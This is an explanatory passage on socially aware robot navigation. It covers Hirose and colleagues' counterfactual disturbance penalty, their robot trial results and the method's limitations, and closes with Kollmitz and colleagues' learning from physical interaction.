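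$$J_{\text{cp}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl\lVert \hat h_i^{\text{stop}}-\hat h_i^{\text{plan}}\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat h_i$ is the person's predicted position at step $i$ and $N$ is 8. If a plan pushes someone 0.4 metres off course at every step, the penalty is 0.16. A plan that pushes them 0.2 metres off course costs 0.04. Squaring makes one large disturbance worse than several small ones. Another penalty applies when the robot would come within 0.45 metres of a person, allowing for its own size, and the remaining terms keep it moving towards its goal and away from walls.

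Hirose and colleagues compared three programs on a real robot, in fifteen runs each.

| Program | Reached the goal | Collisions with people | Collisions with objects | Time in personal space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier program, without the two penalties | 80% | 20 | 6 | 85 s |
| With the penalties, trained on ordinary recordings | 67% | 8 | 11 | 85 s |
| With the penalties, trained on recordings in which the robot approached people | 100% | 1 | 2 | 58 s |

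In a separate test, 17 people, most of them students, walked around the robot while it ran each program in turn, without knowing which was which. They rated the last program highest on all four questions about the robot's behaviour.

The comparison does not show how much the counterfactual idea contributed, because the earlier program lacked both penalties. Keeping out of people's personal space might alone account for much of the improvement. The researchers also asked the people in the trials to walk around the robot, and a collision count of 20 in fifteen runs suggests that the encounters were much closer than in an ordinary corridor.

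Because the baseline is a stationary robot, the robot can be penalized for moving out of someone's way. If it is standing in a doorway and someone has to squeeze past, staying there earns no penalty, because the person's path is the same as in the baseline. Driving out of the way changes the path and so counts as a disturbance, even though the person would welcome it. Hirose and colleagues mention that the baseline could instead be a world without the robot, which would remove this problem. Their program also accounts for only the nearest moving person, so the robot could make way for one person by blocking another.

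A robot that tried never to disturb anyone would freeze in a dense crowd. In principle, the method avoids this by weighing disturbance against progress, but someone has to choose the weights, and the researchers tested them only indoors with few people.

The method also depends on recordings of people around the robot. Recordings of pedestrians with no robot present could only help predict where someone would have gone without the robot.

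People can also show a robot directly what they want. Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a robot a force-sensing shell, and participants pushed the robot to show how they wanted it to pass them. They used the same kind of mathematics that Kretzschmar and colleagues applied to pedestrians, but their demonstrations come from the person the robot is passing and concern a robot rather than another walker.
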